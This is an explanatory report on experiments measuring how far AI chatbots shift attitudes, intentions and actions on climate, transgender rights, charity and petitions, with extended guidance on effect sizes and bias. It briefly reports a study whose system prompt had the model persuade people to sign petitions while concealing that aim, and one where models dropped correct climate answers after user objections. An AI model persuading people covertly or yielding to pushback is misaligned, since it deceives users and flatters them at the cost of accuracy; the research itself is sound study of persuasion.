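# How far AI chatbots shift attitudes and action on prosocial topics, compared with human persuaders and written messages

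## What the experiments measure and how to read an effect size

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think, intend or do. Since 2021 researchers have closely studied one form of it, typed conversations between a person and a chatbot about climate change, charitable giving, vaccination or the acceptance of minorities. These topics are prosocial, meaning that the chatbot asks people to benefit others, often with some sacrifice of their own. Researchers want to know whether the conversation moves people towards the chatbot's position, and whether it works better than a human persuader or a written message.

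A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation. In a scripted chatbot, people write all the replies in advance and the program picks among them; some of the vaccine chatbots tested in research work this way. Newer chatbots, such as ChatGPT, use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that composes a fresh reply to whatever the user types or says. Researchers typically give the LLM a paragraph of instructions and it writes the persuasive messages, as Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. Two people in the same experimental group therefore read different texts. The experiment tests a particular model under particular instructions, and the result may not hold for that model's successor.

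The work began with conversations between people. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired up online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly picked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. They collected 1,017 dialogues to help build a persuasive program, and 54% of the people being persuaded donated. Every pair discussed the charity, so nobody knows how many would have donated without the conversation. A year later, *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) replaced the human persuader with a chatbot, using the same charity and 790 participants. *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups*, by Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024), was one of the first LLM studies. Between December 2021 and February 2022, they had 3,290 people chat about climate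 change or Black Lives Matter with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that they had not instructed to persuade anyone. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) instructed their model to argue people out of a conspiracy theory they believed, and added a control group. Variations on that design now dominate the field.

### How an experiment runs

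Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a nearly standard version of the design. Participants first rated their agreement with a policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control group. Participants and persuaders exchanged up to ten rounds of messages. Participants could leave after the second round, but the typical conversation lasted six rounds and 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again on the same scales, and the researchers compared the groups' final ratings, adjusting for each person's initial ratings.

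Random assignment is the main reason to attribute a difference between the groups at the end to the conversation. With enough people, it makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Dropout can upset this balance, because people who dislike hearing arguments may leave the persuasion group but stay in the control group. In these studies, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left after the software had matched them with a partner, and in two of the four studies the share differed between conditions. The researchers recalculated their main comparisons under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and the AI's lead over the human persuaders stayed above zero.

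The AI works from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the participant does not see. In the petition experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the prompt told the model to get the participant to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The researchers explained the purpose afterwards. How much participants know beforehand varies between studies. Costello and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI, but in the contest between AI and human persuaders, participants did not learn which they were talking to. Costello's team also gave the model each participant's written reasons for believing the theory, so that it could answer them from its first reply.

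Control groups also differ between experiments. People in a no-intervention control group answer the questions with nothing in between. People in an active control group have a similar experience on an unrelated subject. In the petition experiments, they chatted with an AI about recycling, antibiotics, fluoride or artificial sweeteners. Comparison with this group removes any effect of simply spending several minutes with a responsive AI. Other experiments compare the chatbot with a static message, a fixed text that everyone in the group reads and cannot reply to.

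### Which topics count as prosocial

The definition depends on what people would do if they followed the position, not on whether the position is right, and it does not fit some cases well.

Climate policy is the most common of these. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation about climate change. The most frequent was that it has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%). Others worried about the economic consequences of climate policies. Climate policy fits the definition because it asks people to bear costs now for the benefit of others, many of them not yet born. But someone who opposes a carbon tax because it would hurt poor households is also thinking of other people, so a shift in favour of climate policy doesn't measure an increase in kindness. The meaning of a shift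 also depends on which statement people rate. Agreeing that humans cause climate change means accepting a scientific finding, while agreeing to a particular tax means taking a side in a political dispute where people disagree in good faith.

Vaccination against HPV (human papillomavirus, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and other cancers) involves a different mix of motives. A parent who accepts the vaccine mainly protects their own child, but also protects the child's future partners by slowing the spread of the virus. A chatbot could raise acceptance by talking only about the child. Others would still benefit, so the topic belongs in this report, but higher acceptance is weak evidence that a chatbot can make people act for strangers.

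The hardest outcome to classify as prosocial is money moved from one charity to another. In the petition experiments, participants could leave a sum with the organisation behind the petition or switch it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Charity receives the same total either way, and the participant pays nothing. Whether anyone is better off depends on which organisation does more good with the money, which the experiments did not measure. Strictly, then, persuading participants to keep the money with one charity does not count as prosocial. Participants in the first petition experiment could also give up part of their own bonus, which does meet the definition.

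### Attitude, intention and action

One of the petitions, from the Woodland Trust, urged UK governments to protect trees. A participant's *attitude* is how favourable they are to the petition, which the researchers recorded on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. Their *intention* is what they say they will do, which the researchers measured by asking after the chat whether they wished to sign. Their *action* is what the researchers observed them do. To count as a signatory, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click the button. They could give up at any point, so someone who strongly supports protecting trees and says they want to sign may well close the window when the form asks for an email address.

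Attitudes, stated intentions and actions often do not move together, so ratings can be a poor guide to actions, even though they are much easier to collect. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions of the chatbot that raised support the most were not the ones that raised signatures the most. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments online, and a sizable minority of them reflected on their conduct or even expressed willingness to change. Their later behaviour did not differ detectably from that of a control group.

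Most published evidence nonetheless concerns attitudes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve direct comparisons between LLMs and human persuaders. Ten measured attitudes, one measured intention, and one measured behaviour, which was whether people taking a quiz went along with the persuader. Two of the ten attitude measures were ratings of how effective a message seemed, which do not directly measure whether anyone changed their mind.

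### Percentage points and Cohen's d

All the numbers in this table are invented. Three groups rate their support for some policy from 0 to 100, before and after.

| Group (invented data) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the chatbot | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Control: chatted about a neutral topic | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Read a good leaflet | 50 | 57 | +7 |

The chatbot group rose by 8 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the chatbot's effect is 58 − 52 = 6 percentage points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also defines the persuasive effect as the average final opinion in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

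Six points on this scale cannot be set beside half a point on a five-point scale. Cohen's d gets round the problem by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose it is 25 here, which for a bell-shaped distribution would put about two thirds of people within 25 points of the average. Then d = 6 / 25 = 0.24. By the usual rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In more concrete terms, if one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had talked with the chatbot would have the higher score about 57% of the time, against 50% if the chatbot had done nothing. (Hedges' g, which Hölbling's team used, is d with a small correction for small samples.)

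The same chatbot group scores only 58 − 57 = 1 point higher than the people who read the leaflet, and d falls to 0.04. Someone who wants to advertise the chatbot will quote the earlier 6-point difference, which is also correct, but someone who already prints leaflets should care about the 1 point. The choice of comparison matters in real data too. In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. Hackenburg's team also express that gap as 41% more persuasion, which implies an effect of roughly 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A reader could therefore see the same result reported as 10 points, 3 points or 41%.

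Percentages need particular care. Costello and colleagues report that conspiracy belief fell by about 20% of its starting level. On the 0–100 scale, belief in their first study fell 16.8 points more in the chatbot group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 13.8 to 19.7. They give d as 1.15, which looks enormous, but the standard deviation behind it was only about 15 (16.8 divided by 1.15). One likely reason is that the study kept only people who rated their belief above the midpoint, which bunched the starting scores together. With the invented standard deviation of 25, the same 16.8 points would give a d of 0.67. These figures come from the original article. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues issued a correction that revised the samples to 748 and 1,346 people and left the headline result at about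 20%.

Percentage points can also describe a difference between two shares. If 30% of a control group and 42% of a chatbot group sign a petition (invented numbers again), the effect is 12 points, meaning that 12 more people in every hundred signed. A 6-point rise in an average rating, by contrast, could mean that everyone moved 6 points or that one person in ten moved 60 and the rest didn't move. Some researchers therefore report a share alongside the average. In Costello's first study, 27.4% of the chatbot group ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

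### Sources of error

The invented control group moved because real ones do. In Costello's two control groups, whose conversations had nothing to do with the conspiracy, belief fell by 1.04% and 2.94%. People answer a little differently each time, and seeing a question twice makes some of them reconsider. Selection adds a more systematic drift, because a group picked for extreme first scores includes some people who scored high or low by chance, and their second scores tend to be nearer the average whatever happens in between.

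In the early GPT-3 study, Chen and colleagues found that the quarter of participants least convinced about climate change moved 0.2 points further towards the scientific view, on a five-point scale, than everyone else did. We would expect the same pattern from drift alone, and the study had no group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell how much of the movement GPT-3 caused.

Researchers usually call a result significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so someone who runs enough tests will eventually get a significant result by luck. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 318 estimates for individual human persuaders with the AI, and three came out significantly ahead. If every persuader had only equalled the AI, about 16 would have done so by luck, so the three are not evidence of exceptional talent.

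Two practices guard against this. The first is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan naming their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before they collect data. A team with six outcomes then cannot quietly build its paper around the one that worked. Preregistration also separates planned tests from exploratory analyses, which are not in the plan. In the first petition experiment, the comparison between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour was exploratory. Hackenburg's team included it in the plan for the second experiment and got the same answer from new data.

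Researchers also require stronger evidence when they run many tests. With eight tests, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value (the probability of getting a result at least that large by luck alone) to be below 0.05 / 8, or 0.00625, the next smallest to be below 0.05 / 7, and so on until one fails. This keeps the risk of any false finding under 5%. The petition researchers applied the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction to their eight persuasion strategies. It is designed to keep false findings to about 5% of the findings that pass.

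Neither habit helps if participants answer to please the researchers. Someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing why they should support a policy can guess what the researchers hope to see, and may report more support than they feel. Psychologists call this a demand effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by telling some participants what the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Among those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% later named generosity as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those given no hint, so the hint did change what people thought the study was about. Those given the hint gave away 35 cents on average and the others 32, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across three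 experiments with 2,252 people, the team concluded that demand effects in such studies are probably smaller than d = 0.20.

That is reassuring for a d of 1.15 but much less so for the hypothetical 0.24. The ceiling may be too low for chatbot studies, since a whole conversation is arguably a stronger hint than one sentence of instructions. Earlier work reviewed by Woodley's team found shifts of 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations when researchers openly asked for a particular response as a favour, although a later study with the same wording found little shift.

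The choice of comparison can also limit bias from politeness. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) argues that politeness can bias a contrast between two versions of a conversation only if participants guess which version the researchers expect to work better. This protects a comparison between a chatbot and a leaflet fairly well, because both groups have read a case for the same position, but it gives little protection to a comparison with a chat about recycling.

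Two experiments test more directly whether participants were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up to the conspiracy research, the effect persisted when participants learned beforehand that the AI aimed to change their minds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covered policy issues, disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. If participants mainly wanted to please, disclosing the aim should have increased the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues add that they could still detect part of the AI's effect on attitudes five to ten months later, which is hard to explain as a wish to please. But most of the effect had gone by then, and the argument covers only the part that remained.

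## Changing beliefs and attitudes: climate doubt and prejudice

Climate change is the most studied prosocial topic, and the two main papers on climate doubt reach different conclusions about how much a chatbot can achieve. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues report that a conversation with an LLM weakened people's doubts more than a standard written message did. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, by Hornsey and colleagues (2025), reports modest effects in only some of their studies. There is less work on prejudice. The main experiment, on transgender rights, used a method borrowed from human door-to-door canvassers and found small immediate effects.

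### Answering each person's own reservation

Czarnek's team let participants set the subject by naming their main reservation about climate change. Worries about the economy were the third most common, at 8%. The top three reservations together accounted for only a third of the 1,947 participants, so no single leaflet could have addressed everyone's reservation.

The researchers then randomly split the participants into three groups. One group talked with an LLM whose goal was to address their reservation. Another talked with the LLM about an irrelevant topic. The third also had the irrelevant conversation, then read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change. The researchers call this text the "standard of care", a medical term for the treatment a patient would normally get.

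People who discussed their reservation became significantly less convinced of it, while the consensus text had no significant effect on reservations. Both the conversation and the text made people's general attitudes to climate change more pro-climate. The conversation shifted them further, particularly on willingness to make sacrifices, and over a third of its effect remained a month later.

The result on reservations overstates the chatbot's advantage over written text. The text covered scientific agreement, which is irrelevant to someone who accepts the science but dreads a carbon tax, whereas the chatbot could discuss the tax directly. A text that addressed the same worry would have been a tougher comparison. General attitudes give a fairer comparison, because scientific consensus bears on those too, and the conversation still improved them more than the text did.

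Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, raise a different worry about this design. It may produce demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Members of the consensus group could also guess what the researchers hoped for, yet their reservations did not weaken significantly. This is only a partial check, because a text on the consensus is a weaker hint than a whole conversation about one's own objection.

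Republicans' reservations fell substantially, although less than those of Independents and Democrats. People's prior beliefs had no detectable influence on the effect. These findings are slightly at odds, since Republicans tend to start out more doubtful. This is a guess, but party may affect how much people trust a chatbot as well as what they think about the climate.

### Weaker results among sceptics

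Hornsey's team had climate sceptics hold short conversations with ChatGPT. According to Remshard and colleagues, the comparison group read a press release summarising a climate science report. The conversations modestly reduced scepticism and raised people's intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways, but the gains were gone within two weeks. *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, a Scimex summary for journalists, describes the effects as "small, inconsistent". *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field by Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), calls Hornsey's effects comparable to Czarnek's but weaker. The two teams found effects in the same direction but differ on how large and reliable they are.

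A small, steady effect can look inconsistent across studies when each study is too small to detect it reliably. If the true effect were always d = 0.1 and each experiment had 200 people per group (invented numbers), only about one experiment in six would find a significant effect. Mixed results therefore don't have to mean that the chatbot works on some groups and fails on others.

Small effects are also normal when sceptics read about climate change. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 sceptics read either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or an unrelated article. The climate articles raised an index of beliefs, policy support, actions and donations by 0.072 standard deviations. Nearly all of that increase came from belief in the urgency of climate change, which rose by 0.230. A chatbot that moved sceptics by 0.2 standard deviations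 on a broad index would be doing well by comparison, although an effect of that size is still small by the usual rule of thumb.

*Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,405 people who held negative beliefs about wind farms. After three rounds of dialogue with ChatGPT, participants agreed less with misinformation, were less confident in their own views and gave more support to wind-farm policy. The researchers fact-checked the conversations and found no clear case of ChatGPT introducing misinformation. But the conversations did not always do better than static information, and some of the effects faded.

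### What could explain the gap

| | What the chatbot addressed | Who took part | What the comparison group received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czarnek and colleagues | Each person's main reservation | People with any reservation, including feeling overwhelmed | An unrelated chat, with or without a text on the consensus |
| Hornsey and colleagues | General climate scepticism | Climate sceptics | A press release on a climate science report |
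| Pearson and colleagues | Beliefs against wind farms | People who held such beliefs | Static information |

The different comparison groups very likely explain part of the gap. Czarnek measured the chatbot's effect on reservations against an unrelated chat, while Hornsey used a press release on climate science, which may also have shifted people's views. Czarnek's chatbot did beat a climate text on general attitudes, but that text was a message about scientific agreement, which makes one point, while a summary of a whole report can make several. The wind-farm experiments fit this explanation, because people's views clearly shifted there too, and the chatbot's advantage shrank or vanished when the comparison group read something relevant.

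A single belief is also easier to shift than a general outlook. The newspaper articles moved one belief about three times as far as they moved the broad index. The content of the belief matters too. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 10 points over the conversation, while belief in other poorly supported ideas fell by 5, although the chatbot worked in the same way in both cases. The difference between specific and general beliefs could explain why Czarnek's participants became less convinced of a reservation they had just described, while Hornsey's sceptics barely changed their general view. It doesn't explain everything, since the wind-farm beliefs were also specific and the chatbot still did not always beat the static material.

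The audiences also differ, but the evidence is mixed on how much this matters. *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds* reports that people at the extremes of climate opinion were the most resistant to change, which suggests that a sample of sceptics should move less than one of people with any sort of reservation. Czarnek's finding that prior beliefs made no difference suggests otherwise.

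Doubt about the *causes* of climate change may be especially hard to change. Only 15% of Czarnek's participants named natural causes as their main reservation, so the average effect mostly reflects people with other concerns. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a study that varied whom people thought they were talking to. In that study, unsupported beliefs generally weakened, but those about the causes of climate change did not.

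*Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* found a similar split among students who talked with ChatGPT. Their average score for climate misconceptions was 2.20 both before and after, but their support for climate action rose from 5.58 to 5.81. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.41 for this rise. Dividing the rise by the spread of the scores gives only about 0.22, so the researchers probably divided by the spread of individual changes, a common method that makes the effect look larger. The students had few climate misconceptions to begin with, and the before-and-after comparison has no control group. The evidence that beliefs about causes resist change is therefore weak, and nobody has shown that such resistance explains the difference between Czarnek's results and Hornsey's.

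The model's instructions could also matter a great deal. Czarnek's LLM had an explicit goal, and chatbots without one may give way when a user objects. When researchers at University College London, working with UNESCO, repeatedly disputed correct climate answers from 15 models, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study. In about 80% of the cases where a model adopted the user's mistaken view, it did so after the first objection. Such a chatbot may confirm the doubts of a sceptic who pushes back.

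A chatbot without specific instructions may also use the wrong argument. ChatGPT appealed to the scientific consensus in 92% of the students' conversations about climate, compared with 44% of those about flu vaccination. It expressed empathy in only 6% of the climate conversations, compared with 52% of the flu vaccination ones. Czarnek's consensus text had no detectable effect on people's specific reservations, so if an ordinary ChatGPT conversation about climate consists largely of the same message, we would expect it to leave those reservations in place too.

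Instructions are therefore a plausible explanation for the gap, but still a guess. Schäfer and colleagues point out that papers in this field report prompts, model versions and settings inconsistently, which makes studies hard to compare. Settling the question would require a study that varies the instructions and the comparison text within a single sample of sceptics.

### Doubters who disliked the conversation and still moved

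The GPT-3 study by Chen and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, since it had no control group and the model was far weaker than those people use today. But later researchers still discuss its puzzling finding that the people who liked the chatbot least changed their views the most.

Participants had to start the discussion and keep it going for six to twelve rounds. The researchers compared the quarter who least accepted climate science, or least supported Black Lives Matter, with everyone else. On five-point scales, the climate doubters were 0.42 points less satisfied with the conversation and 0.69 points less willing to recommend the chatbot. The gaps were wider for Black Lives Matter, at 0.54 and 0.94 points. Yet the least supportive quarter's attitudes moved further towards support than everyone else's, by 0.2 points on climate and 0.12 on Black Lives Matter. University of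 Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* reports that the climate doubters moved 6% closer to the supportive end of the scale, but in the paper itself that figure is roughly how much further they moved than everyone else.

This may partly be because people judge a conversation on things that have little to do with its arguments. When asked what they had hoped to hear, some participants complained that GPT-3 repeated itself or answered by saying it was not human. Participants also gave lower ratings when it used more negative words, and its tone was less positive with doubters. People can still learn a fact from a conversation they find tedious or unfriendly.

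A later study, *DeliberationBench* (2026), also found that people's ratings of an LLM had little relation to how far their beliefs changed. It drew on 4,088 conversations between people and LLMs about 65 policy questions. Participants found DeepSeek-V3 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities.

Doubters may also have rated the chatbot lower because they disagreed with it. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to check climate claims, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find what they read more credible. Chen and colleagues suggest that the disagreement itself may have helped change doubters' minds. Meeting views that clash with one's own can cause discomfort, which psychologists call *cognitive dissonance*, and people sometimes relieve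 it by changing their minds. The study did not measure dissonance, so this is a hypothesis.

Another, simpler possibility is that the people who disliked the chatbot were not the ones who changed their views. Ratings clustered at the very positive and very negative ends of the scale. If, for example, half of the doubters hated the conversation and did not change their views, while the other half liked it well enough and shifted a good deal, the doubters as a group would show low satisfaction and a large average shift.

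The Black Lives Matter results give some reason to question whether GPT-3 persuaded the doubters at all. On climate, it was more likely to give doubters links to outside sources. On Black Lives Matter, it tended to state a preference without giving reasons, and sometimes said it would rather not discuss the subject. Opponents of the movement still moved 0.12 points further than everyone else. If people shifted after hearing hardly any argument, some of the shift is probably drift towards the average.

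Suspicion of a chatbot's motives makes it less persuasive, though boredom with it may not. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an LLM persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. The stronger of the experiment's two treatments also made people rate the LLM as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and left them less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20).

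### Transgender rights and moral values

Prejudice is partly emotional, so correcting factual errors may not be enough to reduce it. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, therefore built their conversations around moral values, drawing on moral foundations theory. The theory holds that people judge right and wrong by five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Progressives tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives often give more weight to the other three.

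The November 2024 experiment had 2,877 US adult participants. Everyone first answered a questionnaire about the five concerns and rated their feelings towards transgender people. Half then had a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model received each person's questionnaire results and instructions to argue for transgender rights in terms of that person's values. For example, it might describe families who had stood by a transgender relative to someone who valued loyalty, or cite the positions of medical associations to someone who valued authority. Its instructions also told it to be empathetic, avoid arguing, look for common ground and finish by suggesting some action. The other half, a no-intervention control group, went straight to the final questions.

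Immediately afterwards, people in the chatbot group felt 5.2 points warmer towards transgender people than those in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adjusting for how people felt at the start reduced the difference to about 4 points, because those who finished in the chatbot group had started out slightly warmer. With the fullest adjustments, agreement with statements about equal rights and legal protection was 0.09 standard deviations higher than in the control group. Stated willingness to sign petitions, share messages or discuss the issue was 0.23 standard deviations higher.

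Willingness to act rose more than agreement, which is odd because acting takes more effort than agreeing. The chatbot's instructions may be the reason. In the sample conversation Crabtree's team published, the chatbot asks whether the participant might contact lawmakers or join an advocacy group, and the participant agrees. Someone who has just agreed to such a suggestion is likely to give a similar answer on the next page, whether or not they intend to act. The gains had largely faded when the team contacted participants again a week later.

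Dropout is a more serious problem here than in most of these experiments. Before the end, 12.2% of the chatbot group left, compared with 1.5% of the control group, and those who left may have been the most hostile. The effects remained when Crabtree's team adjusted for the characteristics they had measured. They also calculated a worst case, in which the extra people who stayed in the control group had the most extreme views. In that case, the effect on warmth could be as low as −2 points and the effect on attitudes could also be negative. Only the effect on willingness to act stayed positive, at 0.07. The worst case is improbable, but the uneven dropout weakens the evidence for the 4-point effect.

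The value matching was also looser than the design suggests. The researchers had another AI model label the transcripts. By its labels, GPT-4o put most weight on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant cared about. The chatbot did adapt a little, for instance by talking somewhat more about loyalty to people who valued it. It drew mainly on both of a person's top two concerns in 36% of conversations, one in 48% and neither in 16%.

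People whose conversations matched both of their top concerns warmed by about 4.8 points more than people whose conversations matched neither, after adjustment for their values, ideology and other characteristics. But matching may not have caused the difference. GPT-4o tended to appeal to fairness, so the matches went mostly to people who already valued fairness, and the adjustment may not have removed every difference between them and the rest. The attitudes of people who put more weight on purity, loyalty or authority shifted less. They may have been harder to persuade, or the chatbot's arguments may not have appealed to the values they held.

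Crabtree and colleagues did not include a group that received the same arguments without matching, so these explanations can't be separated. Other work gives little reason to expect a large benefit from matching. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on political issues.

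A chatbot can also target the false beliefs that support a prejudice without trying to change feelings towards the group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues did this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, using the same kind of dialogue that Costello and colleagues had used on other conspiracy theories. People can believe less in a conspiracy theory without feeling warmer towards Jewish people, so this result and the thermometer scores from the transgender rights experiment measure different things.

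### Deep canvassing as a benchmark

Crabtree's team modelled the conversation on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers or staff go door to door and hold open-ended, non-judgemental conversations about a contested issue. Canvassers listen, tell personal stories and invite people to reflect on their own experience. In a field experiment that Crabtree's team cites, such conversations significantly reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Later experiments found that similar conversations could shift opinions on immigration.

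Cheaper substitutes for trained canvassers have not worked consistently. *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion* found mixed results from two short survey exercises, in which people recalled a time when they had suffered discrimination or imagined someone else's point of view. Given that record, even a short-lived 4-point gain from a chatbot is notable, because it requires no trained canvassers.

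The chatbot is still hard to compare with a canvasser because none of these experiments randomly assigned similar people to one or the other. Crabtree's team explicitly decline to make the comparison. The canvassers spoke to people at their front doors, while the chatbot's participants belonged to a paid online panel and could close the window whenever they wanted. The chatbot experiment also took place around a presidential election, when transgender rights were unusually prominent, which may have made people harder to persuade.

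Differences in the conversations themselves could matter even more. Some of the canvassers were transgender, so some residents were meeting a member of the group under discussion. The chatbot had no experiences of its own to share, and its instructions allowed it to simulate personal stories instead. If canvassing works mainly through that meeting or through an honest exchange of stories, a chatbot can imitate the conversation but lacks the part that changes people. It could in principle do most of what a canvasser does if canvassing works mainly through patient listening and appeals to values the resident already holds.

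## Changing intentions: climate action among people already concerned

People who fully accept climate change may still focus on actions that hardly cut emissions. They might recycle all year, then take a transatlantic flight that does far more harm than the recycling prevented. A chatbot talking to them has to change what they plan to do, so researchers measure intentions to take particular steps, such as eating less meat or replacing their heating. The effects so far are small at best. In the main experiment, a chatbot built for the purpose raised intentions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In another experiment, real people's intentions barely changed.

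### Which actions people misjudge

In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* (Goldwert, Patel and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 Americans guessed how 21 lifestyle changes rank by the carbon they save. They placed efficient appliances and thorough recycling far too high, and skipping a long flight and not getting a dog far too low. In the ranking the researchers used, giving up one transatlantic flight is second from the top, and a year of thorough recycling is second from the bottom.

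People who worry about the climate also misjudge climate actions. *Understanding misperceptions of climate actions amongst climate-concerned individuals* reports three studies of 1,490 climate-concerned people in the UK and US, who misjudged the actions in the same way and by moderate to large amounts. In *Climate impact perceptions and associations with reported behaviors and policy support*, Frings, Nielsen and colleagues found that people in China, Germany and the US all underestimated how much carbon-intensive behaviour adds to a person's footprint. *‘Sustainable Choices’*, a trial protocol, cites international surveys in which 46% of respondents felt unsure what steps to take.

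Pictures can correct these mistakes without a chatbot. Another group in the experiment by Goldwert and colleagues looked at pictures showing where each action belongs on the scale. Compared with a control group that read an extract from *Great Expectations*, they judged the actions much more accurately and shifted their commitments towards the effective ones. The shifts were small. Among people who guessed before seeing the answer, commitment to the actions they had underrated rose by about 1.3 points out of 100 relative to the control group, and commitment to the actions they had overrated fell by about as much, so accurate information can redirect people's effort without adding much to it.

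### A climate chatbot against a web search

Remshard and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could do better by tailoring its advice to each person, since learning that electric cars save carbon is little use to someone without a car. They recruited 1,201 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A short questionnaire had classed all of them as "Alarmed", the most worried of the six groups in a standard classification of American climate opinion.

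All participants first answered questions about their home, car, politics and existing climate habits. The researchers then randomly split them into four groups of about 300. One group talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had received their answers and a list of climate actions with the impact of each. The researchers told it to encourage effective actions the person could feasibly take, so it should not recommend a heat pump to someone who didn't own their home. Another group talked with GPT-4.1 without the answers, list or instructions. A third group searched Google through a page the team built to leave out Google's AI summaries, and the last group did nothing.

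Participants led these conversations, unlike in most experiments on climate doubt. They asked the chatbot questions, such as whether a year of vegetarian food saves more emissions than skipping a flight, and did not know that a test would follow. This is closer to everyday chatbot use and lowers the risk of demand effects. Conversations with the personalised chatbot lasted about six minutes on average.

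Afterwards, everyone ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions and said how likely they were to take each one. The table gives the averages, and a lower ranking error is better.

| Group | Ranking error (places) | Intention to take high-impact actions (1–5) | Willingness to act collectively (1–5) | Support for climate policies (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised climate chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 85.8 |
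| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 | 3.94 | 84.6 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 | 3.90 | 85.6 |
| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 | 4.04 | 85.3 |

People who used the personalised chatbot ranked the actions significantly more accurately than those who did nothing (d = 0.23) or used the ordinary chatbot (d = 0.20), but not significantly more accurately than those who searched the web (d = 0.16). All four groups did badly. Ordering the 14 actions at random would misplace each by about 4.6 places on average, and even people who had just talked to a chatbot with the right answers in its instructions did only modestly better. When participants instead sorted the actions into small, moderate and large effects, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that three categories are too coarse to pick up the improvement.

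The personalised chatbot's group scored 0.20 points higher than the web-search group (d = 0.22) and 0.16 points higher than the group that did nothing (d = 0.18) on intentions to take high-impact actions. The difference from the group that did nothing just missed significance after the Holm correction (p = 0.051), and the 0.13-point lead over the ordinary chatbot was not significant either. Intentions to take low-impact actions did not change, which is consistent with the chatbot's intended focus on effective actions.

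The comparison with web search slightly overstates the chatbot's effect, because people who searched had marginally weaker intentions afterward than people who did nothing. The 0.16-point difference from the group that did nothing is a better estimate of what the conversation added. Its p-value of 0.051 is so close to the 0.05 threshold that the result still counts as tentative evidence for a small effect. The team had planned for effects of about d = 0.40. An experiment with 300 people per group has only about a 70% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.20.

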